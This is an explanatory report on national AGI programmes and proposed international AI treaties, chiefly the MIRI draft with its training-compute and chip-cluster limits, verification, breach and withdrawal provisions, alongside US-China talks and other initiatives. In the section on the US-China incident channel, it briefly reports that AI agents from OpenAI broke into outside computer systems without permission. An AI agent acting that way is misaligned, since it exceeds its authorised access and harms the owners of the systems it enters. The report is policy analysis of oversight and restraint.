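# National AGI programmes in breach of an international AI treaty: detection, enforcement and the risk of an arms race

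## Is there a national AGI programme or an AI treaty today?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at all cognitive tasks, such as scientific research, programming, planning and negotiation. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is substantially better than humans at all of them. Several private laboratories in the United States and China openly aim to build AGI. Some of their leaders expect ASI to follow soon, because an AGI could do all the work of an AI researcher and so help to build its own successor.

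In the past few years, some researchers, campaigners and politicians have argued that states should stop or limit AGI development by treaty. They fear that people would lose control of AGI, or that whoever did control it could dominate everyone else. An AI treaty here means a binding agreement between states that limits the development of advanced AI. States bound by it are parties, and the rest are non-parties. As in arms control, a government might sign the treaty and keep building in secret, or stay outside it and build openly, in the hope of being the only one to hold AGI.

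As of December 2026, no treaty against AGI is in force, so no state is in breach of one. Governments do have large AI programmes, but most of these have declared aims other than AGI. Governments have also discussed common rules for the most advanced models since 2023, but the talks have not bound anyone to stop development.

### Training runs, chips and programmes

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the billions or trillions of numbers inside it until its outputs fit the training data or score well on set tasks. The whole process is called a training run. Its size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) the computers carry out, each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The computers use AI chips, which are processors designed to perform very many of these operations at once. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of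 the early 2020s, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take a single H100 chip about 320 years at full speed. Ten thousand H100s would finish it in under twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at 40 per cent of full speed. A large run therefore needs a large building, a lot of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, which is why most draft treaties count FLOP and chips.

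A state has a national AGI programme if, for its own advantage, it runs, funds, directs or knowingly shelters an effort to build AGI. This covers government laboratories, companies working to government order, and companies that the government only protects while knowing what they are building.

### State projects, state support and sovereign AI

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has announced a state-run AGI project on the model of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. In that project, the government set the goal, paid for the work, owned the sites and kept the result.

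State support for private laboratories is far more common, and a government can be heavily involved without running a laboratory itself. In June 2026 the US government ordered a block on foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the most advanced models from the American laboratory Anthropic, according to European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call — This Is the Reckoning* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and Fortune (2026) described two months in which the administration restricted and selectively released advanced models with few rules and little transparency. In November President Donald Trump announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,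 argued in an interview that American laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

These measures give the government a say over who may use the models and where the computers are located, but none of them is an order to build AGI. Whether they amount to a national AGI programme depends on how broadly "shelters" is read. On a loose reading, the United States already has one, because officials protect companies that openly pursue AGI and regard their lead as a national asset. On a stricter reading, protection is not enough, because governments protect many strategic industries in much the same way. The state would have to set the goal itself, and by that standard the United States has no such programme.

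Countries that seek "sovereign AI" usually want computers and models that no foreign supplier can switch off, which is a more modest goal than AGI. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Finland's foreign minister compared this to keeping emergency stocks, and argued that a state should know where an essential resource comes from, who controls it and what happens if access ends. She added that this "has nothing to do with the race for frontier AI" (the most capable models of the day). A government that buys chips to run hospital software within its borders is not seeking AGI, and a sensible treaty would not need to restrict it.

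Some sovereignty proposals, however, do aim to build frontier models, and these are harder to classify. Uppsala University (2026) describes three options for mid-sized economies. They can adopt foreign systems and accept that the states controlling those systems may withhold capabilities or restrict service. They can limit adoption and risk falling behind permanently, both economically and militarily. Or they can pool their computing power, energy, talent and data in a partnership that develops competitive frontier models. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and others make a similar appeal in a blueprint. Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) warns that countries that can neither build such models nor get the hardware to train them face a choice between "dependence and weakness".

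France, Germany and the European Commission are planning a European Frontier AI Initiative. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels described it as the best-funded non-profit AI initiative in the world and wanted it to concentrate on more reliable models, citing secure access to the technology and control over it among the reasons. That description doesn't make AGI the goal. But a programme that promises only "competitive" models has to keep up with the leaders, so if they reach AGI, it will have to reach it too or give up its purpose. Buying computing capacity is clearly sovereign AI rather than a national AGI programme, but the distinction is much less clear when a government funds the training of frontier models.

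### What Washington and Beijing have announced

The clearest official call for a national AGI programme came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in the commission's November 2024 annual report was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission defined AGI as systems that are as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains. It added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which brings its definition close to ASI. The commissioners wanted multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies the project would need. The recommendation is only advice, because the commission cannot spend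 money on a programme or order anyone to start one.

A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission by an executive order of 24 November 2025. It is a state-run AI programme whose stated goal is faster science, and the order sets no goal of human-level AI. Trump instructed the Department of Energy to join the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform, train AI models for science on it, and build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) that can test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The fields he listed include biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science and semiconductors. The order compares the effort with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, which has encouraged people to read it as the AGI project that the commission had asked for. One might also worry about what the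 platform could become, since the same computers could train general models and automated research is one of the abilities that an AGI would need.

China's official plans mostly set targets for industry and adoption. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. In August 2025 it followed with "AI Plus", a policy to spread AI through the economy, which aims for new intelligent devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A government that saw AI only as a race to one decisive system would be unlikely to choose these targets.

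AGI does appear in Chinese official language, though. In April 2023 the Politburo, the inner leadership of the Communist Party, called for attention to developing AGI and preventing its risks. The following month, the city of Beijing published measures to promote it. The Chinese term (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) can also mean general-purpose AI, which includes ordinary chatbots. Neither text set a date by which China should have a human-level system.

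Public plans are weak evidence about secret ones, because a government that had decided to build AGI covertly would have good reason to keep publishing adoption targets. The official record shows only that neither government has declared a state-run AGI project, that one American advisory body has asked for one, and that both governments support companies that want to build AGI for their own reasons.

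### The Council of Europe convention

There is one binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China. The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

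News reports often describe the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first international AI treaty. The description is fair, but the convention does not limit the development of AGI. Parties must assess the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, follow principles such as transparency and accountability, and give people a way to challenge decisions that an AI system has made about them. The convention does not cap the size of training runs or list forbidden capabilities. It provides for a conference of the parties to oversee implementation, but not for inspectors.

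The convention's exemptions would matter even if its duties were stricter. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and national defence is outside its scope. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A ministry of defence could therefore train an AGI in its own data centre without breaching the convention.

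### The Call for Control

The closest a group of governments has come to asking for international limits is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September 2026. According to the Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch. They included Stubb and Støre, the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen.

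The signatories want companies to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Their boldest request is for United Nations member states to explore a new institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). Verification means one party checking that another is keeping the rules. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed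 the initiative.

The comparison with the IAEA makes the proposal sound somewhat stronger than it is. The IAEA checks whether states keep promises they have made, above all the promise of non-nuclear states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Call has no equivalent promise behind it. It would have governments meet when a model crosses a threshold, but nobody has yet agreed whether anyone would then have to stop. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the technical thresholds to later negotiation. Even if the UN adopted the Call in full, a state could still build AGI, provided that it tested the system and reported its accidents.

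The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign the text at its launch, as The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out. The two countries with the leading laboratories are therefore both outside it. Countries that did not sign are not necessarily hostile to it. The day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, relayed a Politico report that the British prime minister wanted to use his country's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to secure a global AI agreement, and was presenting Britain as an honest broker. France has backed another text, the Paris Call for AI Security. India has argued for years that AI governance must not freeze the gap between countries that have the technology and those that do not, and in The Tribune's reading it prefers to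 keep its options open.

### The talks between the United States and China

At a summit in Washington in the same week, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a separate, regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for their governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, for artificial intelligence in general, so its use in official documents does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about ASI.

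The channel is meant to prevent misunderstanding. In 2026, AI agents belonging to the American laboratory OpenAI broke into outside computer systems without permission. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, has argued that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion was an accident. A direct line would help with that, but its other uses are less clear. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found no indication of which incidents would justify using the line or what each side would have to tell the other. The Tribune contrasts it with the telegraph link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked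 like. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident. The same question applies to satellite pictures of a suspicious new data centre, which is the kind of event that would matter most under an AI treaty.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The meeting had two results, though there is little public evidence for either. Back in Washington the next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when officials would negotiate them. The statement was still a change of position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would slow American companies and help China.

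The other result is an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions. Bessent told the television channel CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. The Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm a military commitment. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet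 to settle which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough.

Even if both sides kept the understanding perfectly, it would restrict only how their armed forces use AI. They could still build any AI system they like, including AGI. Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and the Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions on China three days before the meeting.

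Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" and that he did not expect this to change soon, The Straits Times reported. Chan thought Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead, which suggests that Trump might become less willing to talk if the lead narrowed. This is one analyst's forecast, made before Trump's remark about guardrails. But Trump has also said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so whatever he and Xi agree is more likely to be a bilateral arrangement than a treaty that other states could join. There is pressure for something stronger elsewhere in American politics. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote in November that Congress should pause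 advanced AI development and ban ASI, and that this could not wait until 2027.

### The G20 and the Bridgetown summit

The American position in wider forums has been more consistent. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported on 1 September that Washington would press other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, ahead of the leaders' summit in Miami in December. The United States holds the 2026 presidency and so sets the agenda. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026), it cut sixteen working groups to four tracks and built the summit around deregulation, energy supply and innovation in AI and other new technologies. Limits on AI development are unlikely to begin at such a summit. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and Burnham's plan for a global agreement is meant for that year.

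Late in 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. By then some developers were also asking for restraint, and on 30 November OpenAI and Anthropic both called for limits on systems that might outrun human control (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). At the close of the summit Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). He said the purpose was not to stop innovation, and he did not call for talks on a prohibition.

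In a video message to the same summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. He also argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they gain access to markets. This would penalise refusal, which neither the Call for Control nor the understandings between Trump and Xi do. But the penalty would only affect firms that want to sell abroad, not a government building AGI for its own use.

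## What would the proposed treaties forbid?

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several AI treaties, which differ widely in how much AI development they would leave to individual states. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that ASI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the full text in November 2025, with a commentary on the articles. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe the numbers in the draft as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

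An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would have put a new international agency in charge, under a council of fifteen states. Under the November text, the United States and China would be in charge instead. They would at first be the only members of the governing council, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body under them would set the detailed rules and coordinate inspections.

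### How the MIRI draft defines the ban

Parties to the MIRI draft would promise not to develop ASI and not to permit activities that bring it materially closer. The draft defines ASI as any AI so far above human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No government would admit to building such a system, and inspectors could hardly test for it safely. The draft therefore presumes that a state is trying to build ASI if it exceeds the treaty's training limits without permission, whatever the state says its purpose is.

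The draft does not ban AGI by name, so a national programme that stayed within every limit would be lawful even if its government called it an AGI project. If the programme broke the limits, the government could not, because of the presumption, defend itself by saying that it only wanted a human-level system. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to come before ASI, and they want to stop development before anyone has an AGI that could automate AI research.

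### Limits on training

Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state would have to report the run in advance and provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and the developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Training with more than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. India or France, for example, would need the consent of both the United States and China to train even a medium-sized model.

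The ban would apply to training runs smaller than some that developers had already completed when the draft came out. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3 and about 4 × 10^24 for R1. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because training methods improve, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in the year of signature would probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. They point out that earlier arms control treaties also set limits below existing levels. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

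The draft sets a separate limit for post-training, which is further training after a model's main training run, for instance to improve its reasoning or programming. Any post-training above 10^23 FLOP would be illegal, and all training of a model that existed before the treaty would count as post-training. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty cannot recall these models, so this rule would limit how much states could improve them. Without it, a government could legally take the best downloadable model and add almost 10^24 FLOP of its own training.

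### Why the limit is sixteen chips

Inspectors cannot check a training run if they do not know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires states to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents at a declared site that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Few individuals own that many, but a single one of Nvidia's larger server racks exceeds the limit.

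The number of chips is linked to the limits on training. In 16-bit arithmetic, sixteen H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed. Real training runs lose part of this capacity, because chips have to wait for data from memory and from one another. At half of peak speed, the cluster performs about 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second. The time it needs to reach the monitored level is therefore

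10^22 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days.

The ban on training starts at a hundred times that level, which the same chips would take about four years to reach. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days for the lower level and two years for the ban, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. Their assumption is more cautious, since a state that wanted to cheat would choose the faster format.

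On either assumption, a small undeclared cluster could easily exceed 10^22 FLOP but would take a very long time to reach 10^24. The limit on cluster size gives less protection against illegal post-training. Sixteen H100s could reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about five months, or in two and a half with 8-bit arithmetic. A state could therefore illegally improve an existing model on chips that nobody inspects, if the model fits in their memory. The draft also limits the memory of an undeclared cluster to 1,280 gigabytes, which excludes the largest models but not all useful ones.

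The limit also depends on small clusters staying separate. About fifty clusters of sixteen H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month if they worked together efficiently. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections (above 25 gigabits a second), or are networked to work on the same task.

States would have 120 days to declare their clusters and move them into monitored sites. Private companies could continue to own their data centres and chips. The treaty would also cover military and intelligence data centres, although inspectors might have to use less intrusive methods there. It would therefore prohibit a defence ministry from building AGI in its own data centre, whereas the Council of Europe's convention would allow it.

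### Research, chip production and permitted uses

A limit on FLOP would become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to train the same model with fewer operations. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. The technical body would class each kind of research as controlled, meaning it could continue under supervision, or prohibited. A state could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, so a national programme could break the treaty with a small team of mathematicians and no large computer.

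The draft also extends monitoring to the factories that make AI chips. Parties could trade chips with one another under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell them to non-parties. The United States and China could also limit yearly production, so that no state built up a stockpile that would shorten its breakout time (the time between starting to break the rules and reaching the forbidden capability). A state that refused to sign would have to build its AGI with chips it already had, smuggled in or made in its own factories.

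Companies could keep running existing models, including the versions of ChatGPT available when the treaty took effect. Researchers could still develop AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling. The technical body could also permit training above 10^24 FLOP for uses it judged safe, such as self-driving cars. States would keep these restrictions until they had good evidence that people could build ASI safely, which the drafters think might take decades.

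The draft would let existing models keep running because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that these systems did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of ASI much just by running. They warned that once a developer had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI development, a treaty would have to control its use as well as its training. Models in late 2026 are considerably stronger. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. Negotiators today would have to decide whether a government could keep running such a model, since the draft's rules on training would not settle the question.

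### One international project instead of many

The MIRI draft would stop everyone, while an older proposal would let one institution continue. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single, highly secure laboratory supported by many states. All other training above a fixed size would be illegal, and the paper suggests a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same figure the MIRI team chose two years later. Member states would check one another's enforcement, deny AI chips to states that stayed outside or broke the rules, and require cloud companies to refuse larger runs. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) describes MAGIC as "the world's only artificial general intelligence project".

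MAGIC, like the MIRI draft, would forbid national AGI programmes, but in return all members would share the results of its joint laboratory. The laboratory would begin with narrow systems for science and medicine, and move on to powerful general systems only if it judged its work safe enough. Middle-sized countries that could never win a race alone would gain from this. The United States and China would have less to gain, because they would be giving up their lead.

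A state that wanted AGI for itself could also try to steal the joint laboratory's models or recruit its scientists, and might get further that way than with its own programme. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want a site cut off from the internet, strict background checks and a neutral location such as Singapore. They admit that if the laboratory found ways to get the same abilities from smaller models, and these methods leaked, others could apply them to the largest models and make those much more powerful. They also leave open how states would agree on the ban and what laws would enforce it, so MAGIC is much less complete as a treaty than the MIRI draft.

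Both plans could still lead to a joint development project. MAGIC would start the project and the ban together. Scher and colleagues would stop development first and consider a joint project later, and they mention a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting their restrictions.

### Higher caps with licences

Other designs would let states and companies build much larger models under licence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, four of which set numerical limits. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* and the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25. Their ban starts at a threshold a thousand times higher than MIRI's, so a licensed training run could be about 250 times the size of DeepSeek-R1's. The remaining proposal with a numerical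 limit, by Al Ramiah and others, bans training above 10^25 FLOP.

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre also limit how fast a cluster may work, to 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP a second respectively, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, the largest cluster that *A Narrow Path* allows would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, which gives inspectors plenty of time to notice. The largest cluster under Aguirre's cap would need less than four months. A state could therefore lawfully own a computer able to break the training limit in that time, and its neighbours would have to trust the licensing system to stop it.

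Nobody knows whether 10^27 FLOP is enough to build AGI. If it is, a licensed national programme could build AGI without breaking these limits. Aguirre clearly doesn't want that, since his proposal's subtitle calls for closing the gates to AGI as well as superintelligence, but a limit on FLOP cannot by itself distinguish an AGI from a less capable model that uses the same amount of computation. The two plans also differ in how they would detect secret programmes. *A Narrow Path* includes satellite and aerial surveillance and the monitoring of electricity use. Aguirre's plan relies on tracking chips from the factory and registering their location, and Koopmanschap and Barten found no measures in it for detecting hidden computers.

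Miotti, who co-wrote MAGIC and *A Narrow Path*, now calls for an international ban on superintelligence. His Persuasion essay proposes that each party prevent the development of superintelligence at home and respond to countries outside the treaty with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. The essay gives no FLOP limit, so it leaves open how large a national AGI programme could grow before it counted as work on superintelligence.

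### Conditional limits and crisis rules

Under a conditional treaty, states would agree in advance to stop or restrict AI development if certain warning signs appeared, such as a model that could automate AI research. Governments that will not accept limits now might accept this arrangement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends what it calls a conditional treaty, although such treaties can differ in what triggers the restrictions. If warning signs were the only trigger, a national AGI programme would be lawful until a warning sign appeared.

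A treaty that halted development only once a warning sign appeared would be easier to sign, because a government that thinks AGI is far away would expect to give up nothing for years. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so the warning might come only after someone had trained the dangerous model. By then, states would own more chips, and some might have built secret data centres. The state closest to AGI when the sign appeared would also have the most to lose by stopping, so it would have a strong reason to argue that the sign did not count.

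In September 2026, American and Chinese experts published proposals that borrow more from nuclear crisis management than from nuclear disarmament. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wrote them as part of a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. According to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* in The Straits Times, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang wants to forbid AI from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy.

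Like the understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI, these rules would leave a state free to build AGI. But they resemble the first steps that MIRI describes towards its own treaty, which are a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by secure channels between senior officials. Neither government has publicly endorsed the experts' proposals. A hotline may also be of limited use, since Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023.

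The table compares the designs. The figures for *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre are those that Koopmanschap and Barten list.

| Design | Training it would ban | Limit on computers | A state's own AGI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored sites | Illegal beyond the limits |
| MAGIC | Above about 10^24 FLOP outside the joint laboratory | Controls on chip exports | Illegal; members share the joint project |
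| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP a second | Possible under licence, if AGI needs less than the caps |
| Aguirre's caps | Above 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP a second | Possible under licence, if AGI needs less than the caps |
| Treaty triggered by warning signs | None until a sign appears | None until a sign appears | Lawful until then |
| US-China experts' proposals | None | None | Lawful |

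### Objections to a ban

A ban would prevent the benefits that more capable AI could bring, such as new medicines and cheaper services. Scher and colleagues accept this, and add that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. They reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and that societies take strict precautions against far smaller risks, for example in nuclear power.

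The reply is only as strong as that estimate. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions about an unprecedented event, and someone who thinks the danger is much smaller could reasonably prefer the benefits. But 38 per cent is too large a share to dismiss, and a government can want protection against a catastrophe without being sure that one will happen.

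Critics can also object that the thresholds are arbitrary. The strictest ban among the numerical proposals begins at 10^24 FLOP and the loosest at 10^27, which suggests that nobody knows where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues agree and would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training, whereas FLOP are easier to define and measure. Numerical limits also prevent some disputes about interpretation. The United States and the Soviet Union used one in 1974, when they limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days without the council's approval. This keeps the treaty up to date, but a lawful national programme could suddenly become illegal.

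The restrictions on research are harder to defend on this ground, because they set no numerical threshold. The technical body would have to judge whether a new training method would advance general AI "significantly", and the United States and China would each hold a veto. The drafters compare this with American law on nuclear secrets, which lets officials decide what scientists may publish. The comparison shows that governments can run such a system, but researchers already know far more about AI than most physicists knew about the bomb in 1946.

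Governments could also abuse the monitoring. They would know where almost all AI chips were, check large training runs and keep track of researchers' jobs, and an authoritarian government could use these powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because whoever controls an obedient ASI could gain power that nobody could challenge, and fewer than ten people might control it. They suggest shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. The risk of such concentrated power is a good reason to accept some monitoring, but it does not show that the safeguards would work in a country whose courts and press were already weak.

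Some people who share MIRI's fears think its draft doesn't go far enough because it leaves AI chips in existence. A state could throw out the inspectors and start an illegal training run within days. If states destroyed the chips and closed the factories that make them, that state might need a decade or more to rebuild, and others would have far longer to intervene. Scher and colleagues concede that destroying the chips would give other states more time, but they keep the chips because they want people to go on using existing AI and believe good monitoring and a firm response could stop a breakout.

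A person can accept that ASI is dangerous without accepting this remedy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues "far less fully" that a treaty is the best way to avoid catastrophe and that states must adopt it now. The MIRI team's report partly fills this gap by explaining why the team rejects waiting, relying on defensive technology or having AI solve the safety problem. Its case for acting now rests mainly on the spread of chips and the falling cost of training, which make a ban harder to enforce each year. These trends give even a government that has not decided whether to ban anything a strong reason to start tracking chips soon.

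## When is a national programme a breach, and who decides?

A state breaches a treaty only if it has agreed to the treaty and then does something the text forbids or fails to do something it requires. The same AGI project could therefore be a breach in one country but not in another. Under the MIRI draft, a party that trains a model above the limits without permission is in breach whether it hides the work or announces it. A state that never joined, or that left by the proper procedure, is not in breach, although the draft would still let parties act against it. Establishing what a state has done would often be harder than stating the law. The draft leaves the formal decision to a council on which the United States and China each hold a veto.

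### Secret programmes and open defiance

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on treaties. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Article 26 requires parties to carry out in good faith any treaty in force between them. A government that joined an AI treaty and then trained a forbidden model in a hidden data centre would clearly violate both this rule and the treaty's own limits.

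A hidden programme would probably break several parts of the MIRI draft, and the training might not be the easiest breach to prove. Parties must give the technical body a register of the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and update it every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. They promise not to hide activities from other states' national technical means, such as satellites and signals interception, and not to punish whistleblowers. An accuser who found 5,000 H100s in an unregistered building would have shown a breach without knowing what the chips were used for.

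When a government openly defies the treaty by announcing that it no longer accepts the limits, sending the inspectors home and continuing its programme, nobody disputes the facts. The legal question is what the other parties may do about their own obligations. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets them respond to a material breach, defined as either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Open defiance is a repudiation and a large secret training run violates an essential provision, but submitting a register a week late would probably be neither.

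Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party materially breaches a treaty with many members, the others can agree unanimously to suspend or end it. A single party can also suspend its own obligations if a breach by one party radically changes every party's position. A ban on AGI would almost certainly qualify, because a state that kept to the limits while a rival ignored them could end up at the rival's mercy. This protects states that have complied, but it also lets each of them lawfully start an AGI programme of its own. Article 60 allows a treaty to set different rules, so negotiators could require the remaining parties to stay bound for some period after a breach. The MIRI draft lists penalties for the offender but has no such clause.

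### Leaving the treaty

A party to the MIRI draft may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets the same condition for withdrawal but requires only 90 days' notice.

The draft is much stricter about the notice period, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, under the supervision of the technical body and the council. It would also have to help them certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond anything they readily found in the withdrawal clauses of earlier treaties.

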